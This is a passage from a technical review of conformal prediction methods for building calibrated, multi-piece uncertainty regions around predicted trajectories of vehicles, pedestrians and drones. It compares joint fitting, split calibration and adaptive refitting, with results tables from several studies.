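The more residuals an engineer uses to fit the shapes, the fewer are left to set the threshold. Lützow and colleagues avoid this trade-off with multi-variable conformal prediction, which chooses the region's shape and size together from all the calibration data. Their method can also give a stronger guarantee than the 2024 theorem, whose guarantee holds on average.

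### A guarantee for the region at hand

An engineer usually calibrates once and then has to live with the result. Under an average guarantee, that result is below target about half the time. In tests by Lützow and colleagues, between 43% and 51% of the split-calibrated regions had less than the target coverage. Their high-confidence guarantee is

P(coverage ≥ 1 − ε) ≥ 1 − β,

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration data. Their main tests use ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, so at most one calibration set in a million may produce a region with less than 95% coverage. Exchangeability is not enough here, and the data must be independent draws from one distribution.

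If the score is fixed, the engineer can ensure coverage of at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − β by choosing a more cautious threshold. Suppose the engineer sets the threshold so that k of the N scores lie above it, and let q be the level that a new score exceeds with probability ε. Coverage is then below 1 − ε only if at most k of the N scores exceed q. The probability of this is the same as that of getting at most k heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The engineer picks the largest k for which this probability is no more than β.

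| Cases for the threshold | Cases allowed outside, 95% on average | Cases allowed outside, 95% with β = 10⁻⁶ | Resulting mean coverage with β = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24 | 5 | 98.8% |
| 1,000 | 49 | 20 | 97.9% |
| 2,000 | 99 | 56 | 97.2% |

Under the high-confidence guarantee, splitting the data requires a larger region. An engineer who has 2,000 cases but keeps only 500 for the threshold can leave out at most 1% of those 500, compared with 2.8% if all 2,000 were available for the threshold.

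### Fitting and calibrating on the same data

The first method of Lützow and colleagues is constraint removal. Each calibration case is a constraint on the region's parameters, since the region must contain that outcome. The algorithm finds the smallest region that satisfies every constraint. Only a few cases hold its boundary in place, usually no more than the number of parameters, d. The algorithm deletes d cases, including all of those, and fits the region again. After ρ rounds of deletion, the expected share of new cases outside the region is at most

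d(ρ + 1) / (n + 1).

With a single parameter, constraint removal is ordinary split conformal prediction, because each round deletes the largest remaining score. Extra parameters make the bound worse. For the earlier interval, fitted to and calibrated on the same nine residuals, the formula gives the same drop from 90% to 80% coverage, since with two endpoints and no deletions the bound on miscoverage is 2/10. Constraint removal still has this loss, but the engineer can use the formula to calculate how much data would make up for it. For 90% coverage, that interval needs 19 residuals.

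The proof needs a convexity condition, meaning that if two parameter settings both put an outcome inside the region, their average must too. A single ellipse around the prediction satisfies this when its parameters are written in a suitable form, but a union of shapes does not. For example, the union of two intervals of length 2 contains the outcome 0 when the first is centred at 0 and the second at 10, and also when the centres are swapped. Averaging these settings puts both centres at 5, where neither interval contains 0.

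For unions, the team therefore uses constraint relaxation. Cases may lie outside the region, but at a price, and the algorithm minimizes

volume + φ × (the sum of the amounts by which cases violate their constraints).

A larger penalty φ enlarges the region to include more cases. After each fit, the algorithm counts the cases left outside plus the fewest others needed to determine the solution. A formula converts this count into a coverage level that holds with confidence 1 − β. The engineer tries several penalties and keeps the smallest one that reaches the target coverage.

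This guarantee requires a list of penalties fixed in advance and a correct count, or an upper bound on it. Both are hard to get for a union. Lützow and colleagues therefore tested a heuristic version, which chooses each penalty after seeing the previous result and replaces the unknown part of the count with the number of parameters. They have no proof that it reaches the target. In a test with β = 0.1, none of its 500 unions fell short, but 500 runs are too few to confirm a failure rate of one in a million.

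### The intersection revisited

Lützow and colleagues ran these methods on the 2024 intersection, with 2,000 calibration cases and 10,000 test cases in each of 500 runs. They compared unions of three jointly fitted ellipses with unions fitted on one part of the data and calibrated on the rest. The table gives the mean areas of the prediction regions three seconds ahead for 95% coverage.

| Allowed failure probability β | Joint fitting (heuristic) | Split, half the data for the threshold | Split, a quarter for the threshold |
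|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.01 | 3.07 | 5.28 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.76 | 2.79 | 3.33 |
| 10⁻¹ | 2.34 | 2.21 | 2.29 |

At β = 10⁻⁶, joint fitting reduced the area by only 1% compared with an even split. At five seconds the reduction was 4%, from 28.0 to 26.8. At β = 0.1, splitting the data gave smaller unions than joint fitting. Joint fitting clearly helps an engineer who wants very high confidence and would otherwise reserve too little data for the threshold, but it has little advantage over an even split, which the 2024 simulations used.

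Joint fitting took a median of 26 to 59 seconds, compared with under 10 milliseconds for the split methods, but its need for data is a more serious drawback. Three ellipses in the plane have 15 parameters, and with 2,000 cases the heuristic could not certify 98% coverage, although the even split could. A single ellipsoid in ten dimensions has 55 parameters and needs at least 2,121 cases for the 95% target. Regions for five future moments, with three ellipses at each, would have 75 parameters, while split calibration would still set only one threshold.

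The split baselines differ slightly from the 2024 procedure. Like it, they take the smallest of three normalized scores, but they find the clusters with k-means, which needs the number of clusters in advance, and take each ellipse's shape from the cluster's covariance. Lützow and colleagues also tried the 2024 paper's minimum-volume ellipses on these clusters and got larger, more variable regions. This is evidence against fitting minimum-volume ellipses, but it does not test the full procedure, which first discards the sparse cells that would otherwise stretch an ellipse.

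Their results also help to separate the benefit of several pieces from the benefit of a better shape, which the 2024 comparison with circles could not do. These are the mean areas for 95% coverage on average:

| Time ahead | Circle | Best single ellipse | Three ellipses, even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 6.96 | 5.08 | 2.03 |
| 5 seconds | 60.1 | 28.0 | 21.9 |

At three seconds, most of the reduction came from using separate pieces. At five seconds, a single ellipse had less than half the circle's area, and splitting it into three reduced the area by a further 22%. The 2024 figure of 68.9% at five seconds, for hulls and a 90% target, therefore probably comes in large part from shapes that can stretch, not only from the gaps between them.

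### Refitting the shape during use

Joint calibration still needs calibration data that resemble the cases the vehicle will meet. Strong wind or a damaged tyre can make the data unrepresentative, and this distribution shift may change the direction of the errors as well as their size.

A common remedy is to keep adjusting the threshold. In the adaptive method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, the working failure probability α_t changes after every prediction:

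α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is the target and err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which enlarges the next region, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one region in ten misses. A later version, DtACI, runs several copies with different speeds γ and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. Both can resize a region but not reshape it.

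Tumu, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *AdaptNC*, add a periodic change of shape. Their method updates the threshold with DtACI at every time step and refits the shape every 20 or 100 steps, depending on the study. For the refit, it gives recent residuals more weight. A residual from j steps ago gets a weight proportional to

w₁(1 − γ₁)ʲ + … + w_k(1 − γ_k)ʲ,

where w_i is DtACI's current weight for speed γ_i. At γ = 0.01, a residual from 100 steps ago counts 37% as much as a new one, and at γ = 0.1 it hardly counts at all. If the fast copies have done best lately, which suggests that conditions are changing quickly, the fit relies mostly on recent data. The method then puts a convex hull around the densest 90% of the weighted residuals.

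A new shape gives every past residual a new score, so a threshold setting tuned to the old shape may be badly wrong for the new one. After each refit, AdaptNC therefore replays the most recent observations, scoring them with the new shape and rerunning the threshold updates.

AdaptNC fits only one hull, so its region can't have separate pieces like the 2024 regions. The 2024 theorem guarantees a coverage probability for the next case, while AdaptNC's coverage only approaches the target over a long run. AdaptNC's proof assumes that the refits eventually change little and that few residuals lie close to the region's edge. Long-run coverage alone is a weak guarantee, since a method could achieve 90% by outputting the whole plane nine times out of ten and an empty region the other time.

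### Three simulations with changing conditions

Tumu and colleagues tested AdaptNC in three simulations, each with 50 random seeds and 6,000 time steps per seed. In the first, a robot locates itself indoors from the strength of four wireless signals, using a model that ignores fading. In the second, eight agents walk through a shared space and gradually react to each other from farther away. In the third, a drone flies figures of eight while its actuators wear out. The table gives coverage (the target is 90%) and average area in square metres.

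| Method | Indoor robot | Walking agents | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptNC | 90.6%, 27.8 | 91.6%, 43.6 | 92.5%, 0.04 |
| AdaptNC without replay | 94.8%, 38.6 | 87.9%, 73.5 | 80.1%, 0.07 |
| DtACI (threshold only) | 92.2%, 43.1 | 80.0%, 52.7 | 87.4%, 0.44 |
| Split conformal prediction | 97.1%, 98.9 | 3.0%, 0.71 | 60.1%, 0.21 |
| Shape-CP | 96.9%, 102.1 | 3.0%, 0.70 | 0.7%, 0.003 |

Shape-CP is the 2024 method, which fixes its shapes and threshold before the run. Its region for the indoor robot was far too large, at about 70% of the area of the 144-square-metre room. For the walking agents and the drone, its regions nearly always missed the true outcome.

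These results do not contradict the 2024 theorem, which assumes no distribution shift. They are also weak evidence about the quality of the fitted shapes, because split conformal prediction dropped to 3.0% for the walking agents too, and both methods use a threshold that never changes. The drone study does suggest that a tight fit adds risk, since split conformal prediction's much larger region still contained the true position 60% of the time.

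The 0.7% figure is odd, however. It amounts to about 42 of the 6,000 steps, so Shape-CP must have failed almost immediately. The simulated actuators lose about 30% of their strength over the whole flight but only about 0.5% in the first 100 steps, so gradual wear can hardly explain such an early failure. It seems more likely that the calibration and test flights differed from the start.

AdaptNC also has a serious limitation. In an appendix, Tumu and colleagues report that about 25% of its regions are vacuous, meaning that they exclude nothing, compared with about 20% for DtACI. Vacuous regions always contain the outcome, so if they count towards coverage, the informative regions for the indoor robot covered only about 87%. The average areas are finite, so they presumably leave out the vacuous regions. The team argues that a vacuous region is a useful warning and that the vehicle can switch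 to a backup controller. That is reasonable for an occasional disturbance, but here the vehicle would need the backup about a quarter of the time.

Coverage also depends on settings the user must choose. For the walking agents, refitting every 70 steps gave 96.1% coverage and refitting every 130 steps gave 87.8%. Speed is less of a concern, because a refit takes about 100 milliseconds and a threshold update takes about 0.1 milliseconds.

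### Unions of regions on recorded traffic

Two studies calibrated regions with several pieces on recorded traffic, though neither used the 2024 templates.

In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (Zhang and Alanwar, 2026), a neural network outputs several possible futures with a box around each. An outcome's score is its normalized distance from the nearest box, similar to the minimum in the 2024 score, although the paper does not cite that work. These boxes change with the input, unlike the 2024 templates, so the network can move them when the road layout changes.

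They tested the boxes on the ETH/UCY recordings of pedestrians and the Argoverse 2 recordings of vehicles. Each region covers a whole trajectory of 12 positions, so it has 24 dimensions. All methods averaged about 90% coverage. The union of boxes had a volume 10^5.5 times smaller than a single box for the pedestrians and 10^16.3 times smaller for the vehicles. These ratios are so large because the regions have 24 dimensions. The average factor per dimension is 1.7 for the pedestrians and 4.8 for the vehicles.

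The comparison does not show how much of this comes from having several pieces, because the network also adapts the size of its boxes to each case. A second union, built from an ordinary mixture model, was smaller than the single box in five of the six data sets and larger in the sixth. In a scene outside a hotel, it was more than 3,000 times smaller than Zhang and Alanwar's proposed union. Separate pieces therefore seem to help on real trajectories, but the result depends heavily on the predictor that places them.

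Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, used nuPlan, which contains more than 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Their predictor outputs several possible trajectories, and they place two intervals around each, one along the road and one across it. They calibrate separately for lane changes, intersections, roundabouts and normal driving. An outcome counts as covered only if the car stays within the intervals of a single predicted trajectory throughout. This is stricter than the 2024 rule, which lets the car switch pieces between time steps.

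At intersections, coverage was 83.0%, 91.6% and 95.8% for targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. The average area per predicted trajectory and time step was 303, 691 and 1,312 square metres, respectively. A circle of 691 square metres has a radius of about 15 metres, and the region has one such area for each predicted trajectory. In normal driving, the area for the 90% target was 96 square metres. The study did not compare these regions with a single region, so it cannot show whether the separate pieces saved space.

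In one of its examples, a car at an intersection turned left, although every predicted trajectory led into the lane on its right. Regions built around predicted trajectories can only cover such a car by growing, which is why the pieces can be so large. The 2024 templates come from past errors, so they could include a piece for a manoeuvre the predictor never predicts, if that manoeuvre was common enough in the shape-fitting data.

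### What later planners use

The flight study *SCORE* calibrates its convex-hull baseline to the same coverage as an upright box and a rotated box, but it does not test methods for predicting moving obstacles.

Lindemann's later work on planning still uses balls. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), on which Lindemann is last author, addresses distribution shift by measuring a feature of the surroundings, such as traffic density. A generative model then produces synthetic trajectories for the measured value, and the planner calibrates on them. Because the synthetic data may be inaccurate, the method adds a safety margin to the threshold.

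The score is the largest weighted error, as in the time-series method of Cleaveland and colleagues, but taken over all agents and planning times as well as future steps. This gives one ball around each predicted position. The safety margin applies to the score's threshold, so it does not seem to require a ball, and a planner could probably combine it with the 2024 score. In a crowd simulator, Rahaman and colleagues found that the 2023 planner, which assumes unchanged conditions, led to more safety violations than the new one.
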